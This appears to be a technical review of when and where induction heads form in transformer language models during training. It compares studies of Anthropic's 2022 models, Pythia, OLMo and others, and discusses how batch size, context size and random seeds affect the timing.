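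Olsson and colleagues also recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted each model's path along the two directions in which these losses varied most. The path of every deeper model turned sharply during the phase change. Learning speed did differ by size, with the larger models' loss falling faster than the smaller models' before the change and more slowly after it. Olsson and colleagues list this reversal among their unexplained findings.

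The study gives two windows for the change: roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general, which is 1 to 2% of the way through training for a large model, and about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Aoyama and colleagues cite the second range as the study's result. The windows overlap by only half a billion tokens, so the small models may have changed earlier. But the full-scale snapshots near this period were taken at about 1.1, 2.15 and 4.3 billion tokens. A change that ran from 1 to 3 billion tokens would be only partly visible in the second of these and would first look complete in the third, so the two windows could describe the same change measured at different resolutions. If the difference is real, size is only one possible cause, since the full-scale models also had better data and included some heads that could attend only to nearby tokens.

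### Why the in-context learning score stays the same

The in-context learning score ends up near 0.4 nats regardless of model size. This is surprising because larger models predict text better at every position, and one would expect them to use context better too.

The choice of token positions doesn't explain why in-context learning scores are similar across model sizes. Olsson and colleagues recalculated the score for the full-scale models as the difference in loss between the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and various earlier ones. The results still differed only slightly between sizes. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, models of every size reduce their loss by roughly the same amount.

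In an invented example, a small model's loss falls from 3.6 nats at the 50th token to 3.2 at the 500th, while a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both get the same score, although the large model is far better at both positions. The large model's 0.4 nats are probably harder to gain, since it has already made the easy predictions. Around the 100th token, the small models improve slightly faster per token than the large ones, perhaps because they are starting to make predictions that the large models made sooner.

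This makes the constant score less puzzling, but it doesn't explain why greater ability and greater difficulty cancel out so closely, which Olsson and colleagues call a mystery. They suggest that the information in context may overlap little with what a model learns in other ways, in which case the remaining gains would not get harder to make. Either way, the score is a good way to tell whether a model has been through the phase change, but it doesn't measure well how effectively the model uses context.

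### What the survey leaves open

Each model had only one run, so a 20% difference in timing between a small and a large model would not show an effect of size if two seeds typically differed by as much. The agreement between sizes is some indirect evidence that seeds don't often change the timing by a large factor. Models of different sizes can't share the same initial weights, so if those weights alone often moved the phase change by a factor of five or ten, the survey should have shown differences that large.

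The shared data order is harder to rule out as the cause, since an unusually repetitive stretch of text could in principle have triggered the change in all the models at once. This is less likely because the small models trained only on books changed in the same way. But nobody tested it directly by retraining the same model on a reshuffled version of its dataset.

A shared training schedule could also make the models change at similar times. Olsson and colleagues report that the phase change does not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. This is less clear for the small models, because their learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens and so stopped rising within the window of 1 to 3 billion. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the two-layer model with smeared keys changed earlier than an identically trained control. But it could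 still have delayed the change in every ordinary model until a similar point in training.

The most serious limit for the full-scale models is still that training doubles between snapshots, so the timing of the phase change is known only to within a factor of two. Across a thousandfold range of model sizes, that is precise enough to rule out a phase change that arrives ten times sooner in the largest model. A steady shift of a few per cent for each doubling in size would be much harder to detect.

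### The Pythia models

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, allowed outside researchers to repeat the comparison. All the models share a dataset and a batch size of 2.1 million tokens, and each has 154 public checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens, about thirty times as many as Anthropic's small models were trained on. They also tested the behavior of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

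Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks. In one, indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" as the next word. In another, Greater-Than, the model reads that a war began in 1732 and must complete the sentence with a later year. For each task and checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest set of components and connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then added up how strongly the attention heads in that set behaved like induction heads or other known types.

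In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to do the Greater-Than task appeared immediately afterward. Name-mover heads, which complete the indirect-object task by attending to the right name and copying it, appeared at 2 to 8 billion tokens. The order and rough timing were therefore similar across a fortyfold range of model sizes.

The large number of checkpoints makes this result look more precise than it is. Pythia saved checkpoints at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 updates, or about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Anthropic saved its full-scale models at almost the same points, so Tigges and colleagues could not observe the phase change in any finer detail. Their measure also counts only heads in a task's circuit, and they note that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful, so the count could miss an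 induction head that formed early. Because they scaled each curve over training, the curves don't show whether larger models end up with stronger induction heads.

Larger models learned these tasks faster only up to a point. On a task about choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, all models above 70 million parameters learned at about the same rate. On Greater-Than, the same was true above 160 million. On the indirect-object task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned more like the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that learning speed is limited by how quickly the necessary heads can form. They also note that all Pythia models see the same data, so the pattern fits a theory in which models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict that data. Neither idea obviously explains why the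 largest models learned more slowly.

### Heads change while the function remains

The same work showed that the heads performing a function can change even when the function emerges at a consistent point in training. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that behavior near the end of training as another head took it up. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

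Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the method had changed along with the heads. They worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measured how much each of its steps contributed at earlier checkpoints. The steps generally accounted for more than half of the relevant effect, and for over 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit differed slightly between sizes. The smallest model did not use duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, while the others did. Larger models also tended to keep the same components for longer.

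That experiment covered one simple task and one model family. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* looks for the same turnover among induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models. It counts a head as an induction head if the head attends to the correct token at least 50 times as much as a uniform baseline would. Of the heads that met this threshold either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both points.

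The lost heads were sometimes among the strongest. In OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, the two best early heads fell from over 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. OLMo only gained heads. In the other models, some former induction heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, and deleting these no longer affected induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, and deleting these still had an effect. Deleting one lowered OLMoE's accuracy on a repeated-token test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss since the model scored only about 4 to 5%.

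Comparing finished models can miss heads that were important during the phase change. Models of two sizes might develop induction at nearly the same point in training but differ in how many of those heads remain at the end. One run of each model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from ordinary variation between runs.

### Newer models and missing checkpoints

More recent open models could give a better test, but most were first saved too late in training. Checkpoints for the original OLMo release start at about 4 billion tokens, and those for a later one-billion-parameter version start at 2 billion tokens. OLMoE's start at 20 billion tokens, when the model already had at least five induction heads.

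Even with Pythia, which has early checkpoints, the apparent date of induction can depend on which checkpoints a study uses. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that induction appears in the 1-billion-parameter model at about 6 billion tokens, but its main analysis skips every checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. The model's strongest final induction head was at 4 times the baseline at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion. The paper's separate check of measurement noise includes the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the best head was already at 125 times the baseline. At least one induction head had therefore formed by then, which brings the date close to those from Olsson, Tigges and their colleagues.

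OLMo's apparent delay shrinks similarly. The paper first counts three induction heads in OLMo at 23 billion tokens, but one of the three heads in the final circuit had already passed the threshold at the first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens. A circuit can reach its final number of heads much later than induction begins, so comparing one time with the other could easily create a false difference between models. The paper's figures for OLMo are not fully consistent, since elsewhere it dates the first appearance to about 10 billion tokens and finds the last of the three final heads only at the end of training.

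A regression by Aoyama and colleagues, covering models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, also found that model size had no significant effect on the emergence point, while batch size and context size did. The regression tests the main finding of the 2022 survey more directly and supports it, although a non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero.

Size may matter more for what models learn after the phase change. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on prompts that contain labels. Both models could already copy a label that had appeared twice at the earliest checkpoints tested, which were at 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. They also had to learn not to give a label when each one in the prompt had appeared only once. The larger model had mostly learned this by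 42 billion tokens, while the smaller one took at least seven times as many, learning it between 315 and 839 billion. These checkpoints are far too late to date the phase change, but they suggest that not all skills based on copying arrive at the same time in models of different sizes.

### How deep in the network the heads form

The position of induction heads varies more with model size than their timing does. The table gives examples, counting layers in the open models from zero.

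| Model | Layers | Where induction heads sit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attention only | 2 to 6 | The last layer |
| Anthropic, small with MLPs | 5 and 6 | More in the second-to-last layer |
| Anthropic, full-scale | 24 and 40 | Mostly in the first half |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | Layers 4 and 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | Layers 2, 4 and 12 |
| OLMoE | 16 | Layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 |

Judging by the Anthropic models, induction heads sit relatively earlier in deeper networks. This makes sense because the standard circuit needs only one layer before the induction head, so a deep model can complete it early and use its results in many later layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found a broadly similar pattern in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 6 to 48 layers. Most of the top 2% of heads by induction score were in the early-middle layers.

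This is only a loose tendency. The three open models in the table all have 16 layers, but their induction heads are spread quite differently across those layers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) places the strongest induction head in layer 15, slightly past the middle, and reports others in layers 4, 17 and 22. Studies probably disagree partly because some report only the strongest head and others report every head above a threshold.

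Training history can also affect the depth at which induction heads appear. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows a 3-billion-parameter model that began with four layers and gained the rest during training by duplicating existing ones. Its twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original network. Copies of the same head were spaced at multiples of four layers, from the early part of the network into the later part. Adding layers early in training disrupted prefix matching, but it soon recovered. A head's final depth in this model therefore depends partly on where the growth procedure copied it, and its ancestor may have formed when the network was much smaller.

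The number of heads that contribute to induction can also change with model size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, deleted heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its performance on repeated random tokens. This took 22 heads in Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28 in its 6.9-billion-parameter model. Venkatesh concludes that the circuit becomes more spread out with scale. However, the deleted heads made up about 6% of all heads in the smaller model and 3% in the larger one, because the smaller model has 384 heads and the larger one has 1,024.

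Three models from another family, Qwen2.5, ranged from half a billion to 7 billion parameters and needed only two to six deletions each. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The two families also differ in their data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Still, a larger model can rely on fewer induction heads than a smaller one from a different family, so the number of these heads is a poor guide to a model's size or how far its training has progressed.

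## How batch size and context size set the timing

Anthropic's full-scale models and the Pythia models vary widely in size, but the models within each family share a context size and, early in training, a batch size. This is probably the main reason they go through the phase change after similar numbers of tokens. When Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size and context size, the emergence point moved by a factor of about 25 in updates and 20 in tokens, far more than any change in model size has been shown to move it.

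### Varying one setting at a time

Their main model follows GPT-2's design and has 50 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer. Each run made a single pass over 1 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they fixed the context at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences. In the other, they fixed the batch at 16 sequences and varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters and a 24-layer model with 350 million, at seven settings each, and analyzed the public checkpoints of six Pythia models.

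Every increase in batch size or context size reduced the number of updates before emergence. Emergence also took more tokens, because larger updates contributed more than smaller ones, but not in proportion to their size. For example, increasing the context from 64 tokens to 1,024 cut the emergence point from about 20,300 updates to 3,200. But each update then covered 16 times as many tokens, so the emergence point rose from 21 million tokens to 53 million.

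Batch size had no clear effect on how steeply the prefix-matching score climbed, but runs with larger batches ended with weaker heads, possibly only because the heads had less time to develop. Every run stopped at 1 billion tokens, which left about 58,000 updates after emergence with a batch size of 16 and only 1,100 with a batch size of 512.

Shorter contexts flattened the climb, and with 16 tokens or fewer no induction heads formed. More than 95% of text chunks that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would have had almost nothing to predict. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' study that models easily learn induction from synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, so a short context does not by itself prevent it.

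Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the number of tokens per update determines when induction heads emerge, while repetition in the text determines how quickly they develop. When the team varied only the share of chunks containing a repeated pair, the slope changed significantly but the emergence point did not. The evidence that repetition leaves the emergence point unchanged is weak, because the correlation between the two was still −0.64 and there were too few runs to distinguish it from chance.

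### A formula for the emergence point

To predict the date before training starts, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the settings:

$$\log U=\alpha+\beta\log B+\gamma\log C$$

Here *U* is the number of updates at the emergence point, *B* the batch size and *C* the context size. Least squares gave α = 13.26, β = −0.37 and γ = −0.62. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

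$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying through by *B* and *C* gives the same law for the number of tokens, *N*:

$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The fitted exponents in the formula for updates lie between 0, which would mean that only the number of updates mattered, and 1, which would mean that only the total number of tokens did. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates before emergence by 23% and raises the tokens by 55%, while doubling the context cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. Using half as many sequences of twice the length, which keeps tokens per update the same, brings emergence 16% earlier, probably because longer texts contain more repeated pairs.

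The table compares the formula's predictions with measured emergence points for the 50-million-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. The predictions and token counts are calculated from the published exponents and averages.

| Batch size | Context size | Measured updates | Predicted updates | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
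| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 430 million |

The formula gets the trend right, but its predictions for individual settings are off by up to 37%. Some of the error arises because the effect levels off, which a straight line can't capture. Lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of updates by only 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut it by 16% instead of the predicted 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches stop helping once each update's gradient is accurate enough. All their runs had the same peak learning rate, which scales the size of each weight change, so a more accurate gradient could improve the direction of a step without making it much longer.

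Across the 35 models in the fit, the predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of .986. This overstates how good the formula is, because both counts include *B* × *C*, the number of tokens per update, as a factor. In the six settings above, tokens per update alone has a correlation of .98 with the emergence point in tokens, on logarithmic scales.

Aoyama and colleagues also put the formula through a harder test, cross-validation. They fitted it to 28 of the models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until they had held out every model once. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation among the held-out models, with an average of 85%. This is still little evidence of how well the formula would work in unfamiliar settings. For example, all six Pythia models have the same batch and context sizes, so when one was held out, the fit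 usually included others like it.

The exponents also depend on the measure of induction. They are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size when researchers use associative-recall accuracy instead of the prefix-matching score. Larger updates therefore seem to speed up the development of accurate recall more than that of the attention pattern.

### Why models of different sizes share a window

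Aoyama and colleagues left model size out of the formula because including it did not improve the predictions. The coefficient for size was −0.0027 (*p* = .97), which would mean that doubling the number of parameters brings emergence 0.2% earlier. The average cross-validation result was 85% with or without the size term. Size was also not a significant predictor under any of the other three measures of induction.

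The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient is −0.130 to 0.125, or from 9% earlier to 9% later for each doubling in size. Over a hundredfold increase, this would compound to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The regression therefore rules out a large effect of size but not a moderate one. The models span 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a 140-fold range, which is slightly more than two orders of magnitude rather than the three the paper reports. Every model above 350 million parameters is also a Pythia model, with different training data and more widely spaced checkpoints.

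The formula for tokens depends on batch and context size but not on model size, so models that share those two settings should change within the same token window. If the batch size is quadrupled, emergence should take 2.4 times as many tokens but 40% fewer updates. Because developers often use larger batches for larger models, a comparison of published models could easily show the larger ones changing later in tokens, or earlier in updates, even if model size had no effect.

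Differences in batch size probably also explain why published ranges disagree. Olsson and colleagues' small models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, whereas Aoyama and Wilcox found a range of 64 million to 2 billion. Aoyama and Wilcox were studying why language models first get better and then get worse at modeling human language processing. Earlier work had placed that turning point at about 2 billion tokens. With different batch sizes, the turning point moved along with the phase change, so the 2 billion figure seems to reflect how researchers trained the earlier models.

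### Applying the formula to Pythia and the 2022 models

The two predictions in this part are new arithmetic, obtained by putting published settings into the formula, and do not come from Aoyama and colleagues. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{1024^{0.37}\times 2048^{0.62}}\approx 390$$

At 2.1 million tokens per update, this is about 0.8 billion tokens. That is plausible, though perhaps a little early, because the climb should begin before strong induction heads appear, and the first strong heads in the 1-billion-parameter model formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. This is not an independent test, because the fit included Pythia.

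Anthropic's small models from 2022 are a better test. They processed about a million tokens per update with a context of 8,192, which implies about 128 sequences:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{128^{0.37}\times 8192^{0.62}}\approx 360$$

That is 0.4 billion tokens, below the window of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues report. The window covers the whole phase change, so the fairest comparison is with its lower end, and the formula's prediction is still too early by a factor of more than two.

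One plausible reason is that a context of 8,192 tokens is far outside the fitted range, and the benefit of longer contexts was already fading at 2,048. If lengthening the context beyond 1,024 tokens did not help at all, a batch of 128 would give the 970 updates in the table, or 1.0 billion tokens at a million tokens per update.

Learning-rate warm-up could account for just as much. Developers usually start training with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually to its peak. In the 2022 models, this took 1.5 billion tokens, or about 1,430 updates, so after 360 updates the rate would have been only a quarter of its peak. As a rough approximation, if the rate rises linearly and progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, *t* updates during warm-up produce as much progress as *t*²/2,860 updates at the peak rate. The model would then need about 1,010 updates, or 1.1 billion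 tokens, to match 360 updates at the peak rate.

Either explanation alone brings the prediction to the lower end of the reported window. Together they give about 1.8 billion tokens, which is also within the window, so the published timings can't show which explanation is right. The 2022 models also differed in their training data and in how they represented position.

Direct evidence about warm-up is scarce. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) finds that when the peak learning rate is high, a longer warm-up can slow early progress but improve later results. However, it measures loss, not induction heads. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 31 million parameters on Pythia's data. Halving the usual warm-up from 1,430 updates to 715 did not change when structure appeared in the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final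 vector into logits. This is some evidence against the warm-up explanation, but the readout may not respond to warm-up as attention heads do, and they trained each model only once.

Learning-rate warm-up may also be a confound in the runs behind the formula. Each run warmed up over 1% of its updates, or 10 million tokens. This took about 9,800 updates with a batch of 16 and a context of 64, but only 19 with the largest batch, so the runs with the fewest tokens per update spent the most updates at a low learning rate. Correcting for this under the same rough approximation reduces the gap between contexts of 64 and 1,024 from a factor of 6.3 to 5.3, so most of the effect of context size remains.

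### Why longer sequences delay a recall task

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect in four-layer transformers trained on associative recall. The length of the plateau, in updates, grows as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25.

Their theory explains the delay with a simpler task. A model reads *L* random vectors of dimension *d* and must output a fixed linear function of just one of them. It has to learn both where to attend and which function to apply. Attention starts out even, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/*L* of what the model takes in. Let *w* measure how closely the weights match the right function, and let *a* measure how much higher the attention score of the relevant vector is than those of the others. Near the start of training,

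$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda(1+a),\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\lambda w,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{L\sqrt d}$$

Both quantities start at zero, so *w* has to grow before *a* can, and each then speeds up the other. The solution is *w* = sinh(λ*t*) and *a* = cosh(λ*t*) − 1. The time it takes for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{L\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon L\sqrt d\right)$$

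Doubling the sequence length therefore slightly more than doubles the wait. If the relevant vector appears several times, the wait shrinks almost in proportion to the number of appearances, because the model's initial attention to the vector is greater by that factor.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for recall is above 2 because an induction head needs two such attention patterns at once. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this explanation with a separate proof that, in its minimal model, the time to emergence grows with the square of the number of pairs. Before training, both attention layers average over the whole context, so the second layer's training signal is diluted twice, by its own averaging and by the first layer's. The output weights need only the second layer's average, so they emerge first, in a time proportional to the number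 of pairs.

The exact exponent of 2.25 is uncertain because some of the measured delay may come from the learning rate rather than the difficulty of finding the right token. Zucchet and colleagues chose among three learning rates for each setting, and tasks with more pairs or a larger vocabulary needed lower rates, which usually require more updates.

Aoyama and colleagues argue that the two results reflect different effects of a longer context. A longer context puts more tokens in each update and, in natural text, contains more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right token harder to find. They think the first two effects dominate in language modeling, while associative recall mostly isolates the third.

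The structure of the two tasks makes this convincing. A recall sequence has only one answer to learn from, at its end, so with the batch fixed at 32 sequences, a longer list adds distractors but no answers. In ordinary language modeling, the model learns from its prediction at almost every position, so a longer context multiplies the training signal. The formula also suggests that longer contexts help even when the number of tokens per update stays the same. Within the fitted range, the extra repetition in longer contexts probably outweighs the extra difficulty of retrieval.

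The balance may reverse at longer contexts. In further runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, emergence may have come later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues think harder retrieval is a plausible cause, but they do not know whether the reversal is systematic. One way to find out would be to train on ordinary text and calculate the loss at the same number of positions in every sequence, so that longer contexts add distractors without adding predictions to learn from.

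### Optimizer and learning rate

The formula has no term for the optimizer or the learning rate, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout. Evidence from simpler tasks suggests that both can matter a lot.

Zucchet and colleagues compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a version of their single-vector task, using a one-layer, one-head transformer and tuning each optimizer's learning rate by hand. Adam shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau 2.1 times as long with SGD but only 1.5 times as long with Adam. These results fit the idea that weak early gradients cause the plateau, since Adam enlarges the steps taken on small gradients. But a single layer can't form the standard induction circuit, so the factor of 100 may not apply to induction heads.

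Results on the same task give some support to the finding that model size matters little. Doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads lengthened it by about 12%. Zucchet and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each architecture, which could account for differences this small. In the few-shot network of Singh and colleagues, adding heads sped up learning, so the effect of extra heads may depend on the task.

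A badly chosen learning rate can also prevent induction altogether, as *Phase Space Attention* reports for its modified single-layer model. At one setting of the new attention operation, the strength of the attention layer's output grew out of control and the model learned almost nothing in 3,000 updates. A lower learning rate, scaled to offset this growth, allowed the induction head to form. Warming up to the original rate only postponed the failure. Ordinary attention doesn't have this particular instability, but the result shows that failure at one learning rate doesn't mean an architecture can't learn induction.

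Changing the learning rate of a single component can shift when some developments occur in training but not others. He and colleagues changed only the readout's learning rate in their 31-million-parameter models, to a quarter or four times its normal value. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and shortened the delay between when the model had information internally and when it used that information in its predictions. The final loss hardly changed. Output-based measures of induction, such as associative-recall accuracy, could shift in the same way, whereas the prefix-matching score uses only attention. In three public Pythia models, the readout reorganizes between about 500 and 1,600 updates, which overlaps with the phase change.

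### Emergence and the final loss

Models that form induction heads earlier do not always finish training with a lower validation loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that increasing the batch size lowered the final loss up to a batch size of 64 and raised it beyond that, even though induction heads kept forming after fewer updates. When they fixed the batch size at 128 and varied the context size, the final loss followed a similar V-shaped pattern.

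Every run trains on 1 billion tokens, which explains much of this. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient but leaves fewer updates, and beyond some critical batch size, having fewer updates hurts more than the extra accuracy helps. With a batch of 512, the run lasts only about 1,900 updates, and induction heads begin to form 43% of the way through, compared with 5% for a batch of 16. The model with the larger batch forms induction heads after fewer updates but has much less training left to use them. Larger batches also often work best with higher learning rates, which these runs did not use.

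The way the researchers measured loss may have contributed to the pattern for context size. They evaluated every model on 64-token chunks so that none could benefit from seeing more text. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but a model trained on 4,096-token sequences made most of its training predictions with far more than 64 tokens of context, and testing on short chunks doesn't measure how well it learned to use that longer context.

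## Variation between random seeds

Aoyama and colleagues measured when induction heads emerge in small language models. Changing only the random seed typically moved the emergence point by about 10%, while changing the batch and context size moved it by a factor of 25. Seeds matter much more in some small networks trained on synthetic tasks, where the seed can determine whether an induction head forms at all.

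### What a seed changes

If a seed affects the timing of the phase change only through the initial weights, any variation comes from how close each network starts to a working circuit. If data order also matters, an unusually repetitive stretch of text could cause the change earlier in one run than in another.

For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models with nine new seeds each, producing the largest public set of repeated runs. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data, because the training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. Two seeds therefore cut and join the same documents in different places. Trott (2025) used these runs to study previous-token heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

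| Study | Runs | What the seed changes | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | 3 seeds at 6 settings | Not specified | Emergence point of induction heads |
| Trott | 9 seeds at 4 sizes | Initial weights and data | Attention to the previous token |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 seeds at 5 sizes, counting the originals | Initial weights and data | Accuracy, internal representations, weight statistics |
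| Singh and colleagues | 5 initial weight settings | Initial weights, with data order varied separately | Induction heads in a few-shot task |

Only the first and last of these studies measured induction heads, and only the first did so in language models. (Other researchers have compared five seeds using the local learning coefficient, which tracks whole stages of training and not particular heads.)

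### Three seeds at six settings

Aoyama and colleagues trained their two-layer, 50-million-parameter model with two additional seeds at six combinations of batch and context size. They published the means and standard deviations as logarithms without stating the base, but only base 10 makes sense. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the mean of 3.507 gives

$$10^{3.507}\approx 3{,}210\ \text{updates}$$

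This is close to the 2,800 updates that the paper's timing formula predicts, whereas natural logarithms would give 33. In base 10, the standard deviation of 0.029 is a factor of 10^0.029, or 1.07, so a run one standard deviation from the mean would reach emergence at about 3,000 or 3,440 updates.

The table converts the other deviations in the same way. It also compares the spread in tokens with the distance between saved checkpoints.

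| Batch size | Context size | Standard deviation as a factor | Spread in tokens | Gap between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1.15 | 3 million | 10 million |
| 16 | 256 | 1.16 | 4 million | 10 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1.07 | 4 million | 10 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1.02 | 2 million | 10 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 7 million | 100 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 1.08 | 35 million | 100 million |

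Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the contrast between 1.02 and 1.16 could easily be chance. Pooling the six settings gives a more reliable factor of about 1.10. With that much variation, about one in six pairs of runs that differ only in seed would have one run at least 20% later than the other. A 20% difference between one small model and one large one would therefore be weak evidence that size affects timing.

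In every setting, the spread across seeds is less than half the gap between checkpoints. The emergence points come from fitted lines, so this spread partly reflects how repeatable the fit is. At a batch size of 16, a twofold difference between seeds would still have been obvious. The evidence is weaker at the two larger batch sizes, because a phase change could begin and progress considerably between checkpoints.

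Refitting the timing formula to each seed's six runs gave an average exponent of 0.47 for batch size (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.59 for context size (standard deviation 0.05). The fit to all 35 models had given 0.37 and 0.62. The choice of runs to fit therefore changed the batch-size exponent by 0.10, about three times its standard deviation across seeds, which makes it a bigger source of error in that exponent than the seed.

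For these repeats, Aoyama and colleagues report when induction heads form, but give no comparable figures for how steeply the prefix-matching score rose or how high it ended. Runs with similar timing could therefore still differ in how strong the heads become.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia runs

Trott studied the other half of the circuit in nine seeds each of the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head *h*, Trott calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it in a sentence of *n* tokens:

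$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\alpha^{h}(i,\;i-1)$$

A score of 1 means the head attends only to the previous token. The analysis follows the highest-scoring head in each run through 16 checkpoints.

This score rose sharply at around 1,000 updates (2.1 billion tokens) in all four model sizes. A single smooth curve fitted to all runs together, with the logarithm of the update count as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation. On this curve, the rise began between 512 and 2,000 updates. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The smallest model's scores began to rise at about the same point regardless of which of the ten stories was used.

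Two of these runs would correlate strongly even if one changed somewhat later than the other, because every run starts with a long flat stretch and finishes high. Most of the 16 checkpoints also come before the rise. Trott's list goes from 512 to 1,000 to 50,000 updates, apart from a second entry for 1,000 that is probably a mistake for some later checkpoint. If one run changed abruptly at 550 updates and another at 950, their scores at every checkpoint could be identical. These data can therefore establish agreement to within about a factor of two at best, which is much coarser than the 10% from Aoyama and colleagues.

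Even so, the Pythia result helps to settle a doubt about Anthropic's 2022 survey. The models in that survey all saw the training data in the same order, so one unusual stretch of text could have triggered the phase change in every model. The Pythia seeds change the data order, and previous-token heads still appear at the usual point in training. A quirk of data order is therefore unlikely to explain when these heads appear, and it probably doesn't explain the timing of induction heads either.

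The location of the heads was less consistent across seeds. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Trott suggests that training may have more than one stable solution. Across model sizes, previous-token attention tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. But the results for position, unlike those for timing, changed when Trott used a different score, the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the current one. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether induction heads use the previous-token heads' output.

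### Do larger models start earlier?

Larger models in Trott's sample had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. This seems to conflict with the regression by Aoyama and colleagues, which showed no effect of model size on when induction heads emerge.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Trott's coefficient for onset against the logarithm of model size is −0.18, with a standard error of 0.05 and an approximate 95% interval of −0.28 to −0.08. Assuming that onset is on the same logarithmic scale, doubling the number of parameters makes onset 12% earlier, and the 410-million-parameter model starts after about 55% as many updates as the 14-million one. The corresponding interval for induction heads was −0.130 to 0.125. The two intervals overlap, so a modest effect of size would be compatible with both studies.

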